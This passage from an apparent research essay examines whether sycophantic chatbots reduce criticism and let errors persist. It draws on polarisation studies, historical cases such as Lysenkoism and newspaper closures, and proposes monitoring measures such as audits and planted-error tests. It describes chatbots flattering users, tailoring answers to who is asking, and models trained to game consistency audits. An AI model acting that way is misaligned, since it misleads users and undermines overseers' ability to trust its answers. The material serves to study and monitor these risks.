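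This study also tested real people, which Burn-Murdoch's analysis did not. The spread of participants' opinions grew slightly after the policy chats, but not significantly more than among people who had chatted about travel. This is weak evidence that chatbots polarise people, and better evidence against expecting ordinary political conversations with chatbots to moderate everyone.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference from the polls, because a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this. The six chatbots had similar effects on opinion, but the study did not measure how sycophantic each one was.

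A simpler explanation is that people in a deliberative poll all receive the same information. A Republican and a Democrat at the same table read the same briefing, hear the same experts and have to listen to each other's questions. Two chatbot users each decide what to ask, so even a chatbot that isn't agreeable may tell them different things. The chats were also short, averaging ten minutes. An experiment could separate these explanations by having chatbots give everyone the same balanced briefing, some with instructions to be agreeable and some without. If the shared briefing closed most of the gap, making chatbots less sycophantic would not be enough.

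Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, probably by supplying arguments they had missed. Partisans have usually already heard the other side's main arguments, so a chatbot has fewer new arguments to offer them.

### When AI drafts political comments

People also use chatbots to write political arguments for others to read. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They placed comments on a scale from liberal to conservative by counting phrases that one party in Congress uses more often than the other. "Death tax", for example, is a more Republican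 phrase than "estate tax".

After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The change was concentrated among people who seldom commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic, including those that seemed to be written without AI.

Replies that looked AI-assisted moved towards the position of the post they responded to. This made replies between allies more partisan and replies between opponents more moderate. The first effect was stronger, so the forum as a whole became more polarised.

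The loss of objections between allies may be the more serious effect for error-correction. People are less likely to dismiss criticism from their own side as an attack, so an ally who politely agrees may be withholding the objection that would have persuaded them. The fall in hostility is a benefit if it makes people more willing to listen, but a comment can also become more polite because it no longer objects to anything.

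Wang and colleagues call the pattern sycophancy, but as with lenient AI reviews of scientific papers, the chatbot's user is the person replying, not the author of the post. Another possible explanation is the method, which counts phrases. Chatbots often restate what they are answering, and a reply that repeats a post's wording to rebut it can look as if it has moved towards the post.

The labelling of AI-assisted comments is also rough. The researchers gave that label to the 30% of comments that a detector rated least likely to be human-written, and it's hard to believe that chatbots helped write so many within three months of ChatGPT's release. The changes were small in absolute terms, with a political shift of about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. The study had no random assignment, and it concerns a chatbot that is now four years old. The findings are a reason to look for this effect in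 current data, but they are not strong evidence that AI is polarising public argument today.

A writing assistant's effect could depend on how developers design it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 711 people discussed politics online in groups of three or four and could switch groups between rounds. Some received AI suggestions while they typed, and the study found that such help can make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups.

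### Who chooses to hear the other side?

In the more successful experiments, the AI gave people evidence or views that they had not supplied themselves. The conspiracy chatbot supplied counterevidence, and the Habermas Machine built its statements from other members' opinions and criticisms. An ordinary chatbot can do either if someone asks. In *DeliberationBench*, people could ask for the strongest case against their own view, but the gap between the parties did not close.

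People may not enjoy talking to chatbots designed to reduce polarisation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Polarisation fell when a supposed ally disagreed or a supposed opponent agreed. The quality of these discussions was at least as good as that of the others, but people found them less satisfying, which is a problem for a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings.

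Eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's opinions, so hiding the disagreement doesn't solve the problem. It may be better to use AI where participants already have to hear the other side, as in peer review. A citizens' assembly, for example, could require each member to spend half an hour with an AI that argues against their initial opinion, using sources that organisers from both sides had checked. The organisers would choose the AI, so its use wouldn't depend on whether members liked it.

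Lazar and Manuali (2024) would object to some versions of this. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, they argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, because fair and open procedures help make a decision legitimate when people disagree deeply. They see more promise in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. But people choose their own assistants there, and can most easily avoid an AI that disagrees with them. An assembly could address most of their objection by using AI only to present arguments to its members, who would then discuss them with each other and vote.

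## What past cases show about errors that lasted for decades

No trial of AI has run long enough to test the fifth step, in which errors last longer. The evidence has to come from earlier cases in which a society lost some of its critics or people heard mostly from those who agreed with them. None involved a machine that flatters its users, so each case is useful only as far as its mechanism resembles something AI could do.

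### Lysenko's control of Soviet biology

Soviet genetics flourished in the 1920s. In 1925 the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. In 1948 the Soviet state banned genetics research.

Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist behind the ban, rose by promising quick results, as Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019) recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*. He proposed chilling the seeds of winter crops so farmers could sow them in spring, and claimed this would raise yields and change the plants' heredity. In 1929 four specialists called the technique promising but advised thorough testing. The government was short of food after forcing peasants onto collective farms, and in 1931 it ordered farmers to use the technique at once. By 1935 it had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because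 treated seeds germinated less well. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

The state removed Lysenko's critics in stages. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences. It arrested Vavilov in 1940, a year after Lysenko and an ally had complained about him to the prime minister, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even then, universities still taught genetics and biologists still criticised Lysenko in public. Such criticism continued for years after his method had failed, but it changed nothing because nobody in power had to respond to it. Longino's second condition, that a community must respond to criticism, was therefore unmet well before the state had removed the critics.

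Open criticism of Lysenko ended in August 1948 at a meeting of the agricultural academy. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it", according to the transcript in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). Three of the eight recanted immediately, and only one never did. Later that month the USSR Academy of Sciences removed senior biologists, shut genetics laboratories and ordered new editorial boards, according to the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. Universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors.

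Lysenko kept the state's support until 1964, 29 years after his first technique failed. He lost it mainly because of political changes. After Stalin died in 1953, repression and censorship eased, and in 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as an adviser to the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who protected him until the party removed Khrushchev from power. A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

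Other countries' experience suggests that the error could spread without coercion but faded sooner without it. In Hungary, critics began attacking the doctrine in 1953, and in Poland, articles promoting it disappeared from the mass media after 1956. In Japan, where nobody had to believe it, some left-wing scientists found it attractive, and specialists discussed it seriously until the mid-1950s.

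It is hard to estimate how much food the Soviet Union lost because of Lysenkoism, since collectivisation, drought and war were reducing harvests too. Party officials also planned a meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped the plan because nuclear research had military value. The leadership apparently tolerated false theories more easily in a field where other people suffered the consequences.

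The analogy with agreeable AI is weak in one important respect, because many Soviet biologists only pretended to agree with Lysenko, while people in the lock-in model sincerely become more certain. One breeder who had used genetic methods to develop a rust-resistant wheat told the 1948 meeting that his work rested on Lysenko's approach. Private doubt made recovery easier, since biologists could return to genetics once it was safe, and several physics institutes had set up genetics laboratories by 1957. If years of validation from AI removed that doubt, fewer people would be ready to correct an error when they had the chance.

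The analogy is stronger if we compare the chatbot with Lysenko himself. He told Stalin what Stalin wanted to hear. Geneticists said new crop varieties would take four or five years, and Lysenko said two or three. He promised a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. Like Stalin, he also believed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. His flattery did so much damage because Stalin could silence everyone else. An agreeable assistant may likewise do more harm when one powerful official uses it than when many ordinary people do, but only where the official can already ignore or punish critics.

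### When a leading scientist dies

Critics may also stay away when nobody threatens them. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61.

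They used a tool that groups medical papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been active. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields linked to eminent scientists who were still alive. If publications changed after a death in the first group but not in the second, the death was the likely cause.

After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Five years later, the increase had offset the decline. The newcomers mostly came from other subfields. Their output of papers that later ranked among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers did not increase.

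Few of the dead scientists could have blocked these outsiders directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications for US government health research grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. Consistent with this, the number of papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, but by only about 4% after the deaths of the others, a rise that could be due to chance. Age seems to matter less than Planck's remark implies. Earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) interprets the results as showing that resistance often comes from a person's position and influence.

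This is good evidence that a dominant figure can keep rival ideas out of a field for years without silencing anyone. It is much weaker evidence that this keeps errors in place, because the newcomers' work did not generally overturn what the field believed. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so other fields lost the papers that these fields gained. Azoulay and colleagues call the overall effect on society ambiguous, since a strong leader may help a young field develop.

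Agreeable AI could weaken or strengthen this kind of deterrence. An outsider who asks a chatbot whether her idea is worth pursuing will probably get encouragement, which might make her less reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. But a chatbot trained on the famous scientist's papers, and on the many papers that cite them, could prolong that scientist's influence long after death.

### Towns that lost their newspaper

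Earlier newspaper closures give some idea of what could happen if AI summaries cost news sites too many readers.

American local governments borrow by selling bonds, and investors demand more interest when they think a government is badly run. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) examined 204 closures of daily newspapers between 1996 and 2015. From the third year after a closure, interest on the county's new bonds was on average 0.055 percentage points higher. The rise was 0.106 percentage points for bonds that a government repays from the income of a particular project, where money is easier to misuse.

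A county in economic decline might lose both its newspaper and its good credit, so Gao and colleagues made several further comparisons.

| Comparison | Rise in interest (basis points) |
|---|---|
| All closures | 5.5 |
| Against a neighbouring county of similar population with its own newspaper | 7.3 |
| Closures in counties that had few newspapers | 10.3 |
| Closures in counties that had many newspapers | No significant change |
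| Closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist | 4 to 6 |

Craigslist, a classified advertising website, took revenue from newspapers and reached different places at different times. Its arrival made a newspaper closure about ten percentage points more likely but had no obvious direct effect on a county's borrowing. The results are all consistent, so the closures themselves probably raised borrowing costs.

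The cost is real but smaller than the study's best-known figure, $650,000 per bond issue. Gao and colleagues calculated that figure for a rise of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million over ten years, but the average rise was 5.5 basis points, which would cost about $360,000. Rebuild Local News, a campaign group, extrapolates from the study to estimate $1.1 billion in extra borrowing costs. That estimate is less reliable because the study left out the 1,863 counties that had no daily newspaper at any time in the period. "Closure" is also a loose term here. About half of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of the data had only cut back to fewer than four issues a week, although excluding them did not significantly change the results.

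Local governments also spent more after a newspaper closed. They employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, and their deficits grew by about $53 per resident. An extreme example is Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles whose newspaper shut down in the late 1990s. The town hired a manager in 1993 at $72,000 a year and was paying him $787,637 by 2010, when reporters from the Los Angeles Times looked into officials' salaries. Two months later, prosecutors charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million. Residents had doubts and had tried for years to interest the media, but the town had no one with the time and skill to check them.

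Companies also behave worse after a local newspaper closes, according to *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022). The study covers 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, at 10,647 sites between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a closure, violations at local sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with sites elsewhere. The rise in violations is tiny. Even if every site had lost its newspaper, it would have added only about 16 to the sample's average of about 1,470 violations a year. The larger rise in penalties may mean that violations became more serious. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper.

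Heese and colleagues could count only the violations that regulators detected. If a closure also made violations harder to detect, the true increase was larger.

Heese and colleagues cite earlier research showing that local media cover local companies too favourably because those companies buy advertisements. This commercial sycophancy resembles that of a chatbot trained on its users' approval. Yet violations still rose when local newspapers closed, so having a newspaper with a motive to flatter companies seems to have been better than having no newspaper.

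The value of the closures for predicting AI's effects depends on how much reporting AI eliminates. A closure removes a newspaper at once, while AI summaries have so far taken a fraction of websites' clicks. The internet did not make up for the lost newspapers. Borrowing costs rose about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use, and Gao and colleagues argue that online outlets mostly passed on news that others had gathered. A chatbot also depends on someone else to attend the council meeting, though it could read budgets and minutes that no reporter has time for. The two studies show more waste and misconduct after closures, but neither measured what residents believed, so they don't show that false beliefs lasted longer.

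### Less agreement on Facebook

By the late 2010s, many people feared that social media was trapping users in "echo chambers", where they mostly saw opinions like their own. This fear closely resembles the worry about agreeable AI, and researchers have had more time to test it.

During the 2020 US election campaign, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For about half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. Researchers from Facebook's owner, Meta, worked on the study, but the company could not block publication.

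Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, which included hostility towards the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They would therefore have detected a change of 0.20, the size of the drop in satisfaction with social contact that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks with a flattering chatbot.

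Still, the experiment only slightly changed the political content people saw. It removed about 51 like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political. If the same proportion applied to the removed posts, participants lost three or four political posts a day. Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced most of the removed posts, and participants became more likely to click on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

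Nyhan and colleagues also note that adding like-minded content might polarise people even if removing it does not depolarise them. They did not test this, for ethical reasons. Their experiment also could not undo the effects of years on Facebook, though they found no sign that the results differed between newer and long-time users.

Reviews of the wider research disagree about whether echo chambers exist. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies and found that the answer depended largely on the method. Studies of who connects with whom on a platform often support the idea, while surveys and studies of everything people read and watch tend to challenge it. Both findings can be right, because someone may follow only allies on one site and still hear opponents on television. Hartmann and colleagues add that studies finding no echo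 chambers may be harder to publish, and that most of the research concerns the United States.

Even where echo chambers exist, they may not be what polarises people. In the mathematical model of *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), showing each group only the other side's posts can make the groups behave more differently than showing them only their own side's. The paper also cites a 2017 study by Boxell and colleagues, which found no link between internet use and the growth of polarisation across demographic groups. *Beyond partisan filters*, however, cites several studies in which partisan media contributed to polarisation. Still, the strongest claims about echo chambers, like earlier alarms about writing and printing, seem to have overstated how much a new medium changes what people believe.

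This is only moderately reassuring about chatbots. A Facebook feed shows a user what her friends and favourite pages have posted, much of it about family or hobbies, whereas a chatbot responds to a claim she has just made, often one she wants checked. The typical Facebook user got about 15% of her feed from sources on the other side, while an assistant that always agreed would give her no opposing views. However, an ordinary chatbot supplies some opposing arguments that a like-minded feed may leave out.

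### Missing critics and unchanged opinions

The damage in the newspaper cases is compatible with the lack of change on Facebook because the two concern different steps. Nyhan and colleagues tested the second step by changing what people heard and measuring what they believed. A newspaper closure weakens an institution of disagreement, which is the fourth step, and researchers measured how officials and companies behaved afterward. Borrowing costs and penalties can rise even if no resident's opinions become more extreme. These cases therefore give more reason to fear AI that deprives critics of money, independence or an audience than AI that merely agrees with people about politics.

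These cases don't test the third step, because none of them involved people who stopped consulting critics because something more agreeable was always available. Soviet biologists stopped criticising out of fear, outsiders avoided a famous scientist's field because a challenge looked unpromising, and newspapers closed for lack of money.

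## Which indicators to monitor

Gao and colleagues published their study of newspaper closures in 2020, up to 24 years after the closures. For agreeable AI, researchers could start collecting evidence now. The earlier steps in the chain should also change first, giving some warning before errors start to last longer. Seven measures would cover all five steps.

| Step | Measure | Who collects it, or could | How soon it would move |
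|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistants validate | What chatbots tell users with opposite views about a settled claim | University auditors, irregularly | Days after a model update |
| 2. Users grow surer | Gap between people with opposite leanings, with an ordinary chatbot and with none | Academic teams, in one-off trials | Within a year |
| 3. Users consult critics less | Share of people who heard a good objection to their views in the past month | National surveys could add the question | About five years |
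| 4. Weaker criticism | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Conferences and journals could | One round of reviewing |
| 4. Weaker criticism | Disagreement between two committees judging the same papers | NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021 | One or two rounds |
| 5. Errors last longer | Citations of papers after retraction, and chatbots' use of their claims | Anyone with citation records and a list of retractions | Two to three years |
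| 5. Errors last longer | Public accuracy on settled factual questions | Long-running national surveys | Five years or more |

The next table suggests how to read each one.

| Measure | Warning | Reassuring | What else could cause a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite users | Half the main systems change their position to suit the user | All keep the same, correct position | Different topics or wording |
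| Trials | The gap is no longer smaller than without a chatbot | The gap stays about a fifth smaller | Different participants or tasks |
| Objections heard | Down 5 points in five years, with no matching rise in objections from AI | Steady, or AI makes up the loss | Remote work, elections |
| Planted errors | Catch rate falls 10 points | Catch rate rises, even for omissions | Overworked reviewers, harder errors |
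| Two committees | Less disagreement, but no more planted errors caught | Less disagreement and more errors caught | Clearer criteria, more obviously weak papers |
| Retracted papers | They keep more of their citations than before 2022 | Citations fall faster, and chatbots mention the retraction | Clearer or vaguer retraction notices |
| Public accuracy | Down 5 points on most questions in five years | Steady or rising | Schooling, news events, new survey methods |

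These levels are judgements, so whoever runs the monitoring should publish them before the data arrive. If each of the seven measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in about 30% of years (1 − 0.95⁷). One bad reading should therefore lead to a repeat test before anyone acts on it.

### Putting the same question to chatbots as different people

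Auditing chatbots is cheap enough to do every week. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, proposes asking them about many topics daily or weekly and tracking the answers, because researchers usually can't recover old answers later. For example, someone studying in 2030 what ChatGPT told people about voting in 2026 will depend on replies that were saved at the time.

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) released code that could do part of this job. They asked 25 models for facts on 15 topics, such as vaccine safety and gun control. They asked each question 100 times, each time describing the user as a different fictional American, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. A score of 1 would mean all the answers had the same meaning. Average scores ranged from 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4.

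Chatbots' answers vary even when the user stays the same, so the researchers also asked each model one question 100 times as the same person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people varied more than repeated answers to one person. This control covered only one topic, so it is a weak baseline for the other 14.

Some of the variation was harmless. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about border security, comparing border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max's variation on the same topic is harder to excuse, because its answers began with facts about enforcement for a group of users with an average age of 39 and with geography for a group with an average age of 21.

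The score has weaknesses as a warning signal. A model that told everyone the same falsehood would score perfectly, so the test cannot detect shared error. Banyas and colleagues also set their pass mark at the average score of all the models, 0.8555, which would fall if every model got worse. The descriptions of users included details such as age and occupation but not political opinions. Grok scored highest in this test, yet it adapted to users' politics in Timoneda's experiment.

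A better audit would use questions with known answers and simulated users who state opposite views and press for agreement. It should also test the apps people use, because *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that a chatbot's behaviour depends on the interface as well as the model.

Auditors could also track the share of a chatbot's arguments that support the user's view. For the ordinary chatbot, that share was 62%. If the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured shrinks steadily as the share rises, reaching zero at about 80%, a rise to 70% would remove nearly half of it. That would make 70% a useful warning level, because chatbots would still be doing some good at that point.

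### Repeating the trials on people

Monitoring requires audits and trials repeated as models change, because what a chatbot says is a poor guide to its effect on people. Each trial needs a control group that either uses no chatbot or has a conversation about an unrelated topic.

*DeliberationBench* shows why monitoring the spread of opinions requires a control group. After people discussed policy with a chatbot, the spread of their opinions (the standard deviation) grew by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the earlier deliberative polls. The growth was statistically significant on its own, but it did not differ significantly from the change among people who had only chatted about travel (p = 0.07). Without that control group, a monitor would have raised an alarm on weak evidence. Repeating the trial would help show whether the two groups really differed.

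The polls used for comparison also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll on it, and they expect many of their other questions to need new polls soon.

Detecting a change in an effect takes more people than detecting the effect. A simple trial needs 1,570 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.1 from one year to the next, with the same chance, takes about 3,140 people per group each year, because both years' estimates contain random error. A trial needs fewer people if each person makes several decisions, some with a chatbot and some without, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

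### How many people a survey needs

The simplest way to monitor the third step is to survey people on whether they have heard a good reason to doubt one of their opinions in the past month, and whether it came from a person or an AI. The survey needs to cover both because an assistant that raises good objections could make up for a friend who no longer does.

Suppose that half of those surveyed say yes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ between two surveys, at the usual 5% significance level, each survey needs about

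n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ² ≈ 3.92 / δ²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, while 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when people are evenly divided.

| Change to detect | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 390 |

A typical poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more. If the share of people who had heard a good objection fell by 1 point a year, it would drop from 50% to 30% in twenty years, but two such polls a year apart would almost certainly not detect the decline.

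Repeating the survey over more years helps more than surveying more people each year. Six annual surveys of about 1,100 people each, analysed together, would have an 80% chance of detecting a steady fall of 1 point a year, because the early and late surveys would differ by several points. The table of measures therefore gives five years for this measure. The calculation allows only for random sampling error. An election or a small change in the question's wording could easily shift answers by more than a point, and a larger sample would not remove that error.

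Interviewing the same people each time also helps. If the correlation between a person's answers in two surveys is 0.7, the number of people needed to detect a 1-point change falls from 39,000 to about 12,000. However, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that people drop out of long studies and may use chatbots differently when they know researchers are watching. If people who had lost touch with their critics were more likely to drop out, the results would understate the problem.

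Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations over long periods and link them to established psychological questionnaires. Some researchers have instead used a model to infer people's traits from their writing, but Mitchell and colleagues regard such scores as weak approximations. The third step is also hard to monitor because a chat log doesn't show whether the user called a friend.

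### Early signs in public posts

People sometimes describe their AI habits in public before anyone runs a survey. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about becoming attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

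This is encouraging because the method needs no data from the company. But Dai and colleagues developed it after the event, when they knew which trend mattered. A fairer test is whether it detects the next problem early without many false alarms. Their website, which they update daily, should help show whether it does.

Public posts are also a poor guide to habits that have become ordinary. Dai and colleagues found that posts about uses such as programming declined over the three years, and suggest that people stopped finding these uses worth posting about. Posts about asking a chatbot instead of a colleague could likewise disappear just as the habit became universal. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general population.

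### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can stop being informative once people have a reason to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. AI reviewers' scores are an example, because authors can raise them by having a model reword a paper without adding results.

The same could happen to audits. Banyas and colleagues hope that companies will compete to beat their pass mark, and they link their test to a 2025 US executive order on ideological neutrality in AI used by the government. A company could raise its score by training its model to give everyone the same few stock facts. The answers would become more consistent but no more accurate, and the model might still give way when a user argued with it.

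Hewitt and colleagues say developers should not train models to match their deliberative polls. A model could produce the same shifts in opinion by quite different means. It might also sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and training it to match the poll would then make it worse.

A company can train a model to pass a known set of questions, so auditors can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. They can also measure outcomes that are hard to fake, such as whether several thousand people make better decisions after using the model.

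### Few records from before chatbots

A change in an indicator is hard to interpret without knowing what was normal before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Earlier records exist for some measures. For example, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021.

Repeating the experiment would be feasible but would require many extra reviews. Each round would need about 1,100 papers to detect a fall in disagreement from 25% of decisions, the 2014 rate, to 20%. At four extra reviews per paper, that comes to 4,400 reviews per round, about 6% of the number ICLR collected for 2026.

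ICLR's published reviews provide another baseline. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar different reviews of the same paper were, again on a scale where 1 means the same content. Across 60 papers, human reviews averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. The same calculation on ICLR's reviews from before 2022 would show what was normal. A steady rise towards 0.88 in later reviews would suggest that each extra reviewer was adding less.

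Less disagreement could also be an improvement, since the 2014 and 2021 committees disagreed partly because human judgement is erratic. Two committees might agree more because AI helped both notice the same real faults, or because both relied on the same mistaken AI. The share of planted errors that committees catch can distinguish these cases, because it should rise in the first but not the second.

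Some surveys also have years of past results for comparison. The General Social Survey in the United States has asked the public basic science questions since 2006, including whether antibiotics kill viruses. The answers can show whether fewer people know established facts, but they can't reveal undiscovered mistakes that experts and the public share.

No such history exists for the question about hearing a good objection. The next best option is to start collecting data now and compare people in places that adopt AI at different times. Trials in which people give up AI for a while, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, can only partly make up for the missing history, because the participants still live among people who use AI.

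### Fewer corrections, or fewer errors?

The number of reported errors can fall either because there are fewer errors or because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers for a conference report 1,000 errors in submitted papers one year and 800 the next. If they caught half of all errors in both years, the total fell from 2,000 to 1,600. But if the papers contained 2,000 errors in both years, the reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 40%.

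Planted errors can help show whether a fall in reported errors comes from better papers or worse checking. Each year, the organisers put 400 known errors into test papers and send these out with the real ones. If reviewers catch 200 of the planted errors in both years, their checking has held steady and the papers have improved. If they catch 200 and then 160, the checking has got worse. Dividing the number of real errors reported by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many there were.

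The test needs about 400 planted errors to detect a 10-point change, just as a survey needs about 390 people. With 100 errors, the organisers could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. If each test paper contained two errors and went to four reviewers, 400 errors would require 800 reviews, about 1% of ICLR's total.

The estimate of real errors is accurate only if reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate. If they catch half of the planted errors but only a quarter of the real ones, the papers contain twice as many errors as estimated. The trend is still informative as long as the planted errors stay equally hard to find. Errors planted by a language model may be unusually easy for other models to spot, so human experts should plant some of the errors, copying mistakes that led to real retractions. They should include omissions, since these were the only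 planted errors that every system in Litvak's comparison missed.

ICML came close to such a test when it added hidden material to thousands of papers to catch reviewers who used AI. This showed that organisers can modify papers on that scale, but it did not measure whether reviewers could find a mistake. To plant errors fairly, organisers would need the authors' consent and should warn reviewers that some papers are tests. They would also have to make sure that no test paper was published.

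Newspapers can't print false stories as a test, but an editor could plant errors in drafts before they reach the fact-checkers. Outsiders could also report real mistakes to many newspapers and measure how long the corrections take. The second method tests whether an institution responds to criticism, which is one of Longino's conditions.

A rise in retractions can also mean either more fraud or better checking. The time journals take to retract papers is misleading because recent papers will always seem to be corrected quickly. Any 2025 paper that a journal has already retracted took at most two years to retract, whereas Wakefield's took twelve. A fairer comparison is the share of each year's papers that journals retract within a fixed period, such as three years.

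Citations after a retraction are easier to interpret because somebody has already found the error, so the only unknown is how fast the news spreads. Citation records also go back decades, so they provide a baseline. Auditors could also test chatbots by asking about the retracted claim every month and recording when each system stops presenting it as sound.

### What monitors need from AI companies

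Most of these measures don't require data from AI companies. Auditors can buy access to chatbots, and the trials, surveys and planted errors need funding and help from conferences and newspapers. Researchers would need company data mainly to explain why a measure changed, since that requires knowing who was using which version of a chatbot, and for what.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments collect data on how AI is used and link it to records of harm. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of medicines after approval. The data they suggest requesting includes the number of users, how much each industry and region uses AI, and what people use it for, such as therapy or screening job applicants. They acknowledge that users expect privacy and that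 companies may not want competitors to see such figures. They also warn that if disclosure is voluntary, the companies that share the most may not be typical.

On sycophancy, Georgetown Law (2025) recommends that companies allow audits and independent evaluation and make public disclosures. Outsiders would learn more from these measures than they can by buying access, but companies would have to carry them out, and a company with embarrassing results would have a reason to delay.

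Users can also supply data. European data protection law gives people a right to the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. Of these, 60% said they preferred AI tools to traditional search engines for finding information. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) obtained ChatGPT and Gemini histories through a data company that paid volunteers to share them. Neither method needs the AI company's approval. However, people willing to share their private chats may not be typical, and those with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing.

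The largest change in researchers' access to data is about to happen in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Researchers approved by a national regulator will then be able to request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse, elections and mental well-being.

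The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain the rules for access. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, and publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the company a request, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. The company may ask for changes to the request, but it can't automatically refuse on commercial grounds. Access may still be slow in practice. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data.

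It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, whereas most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. The paper argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for monitoring sycophancy because a chatbot has more opportunity to agree with a user who describes a quarrel than with one who looks up a train timetable.

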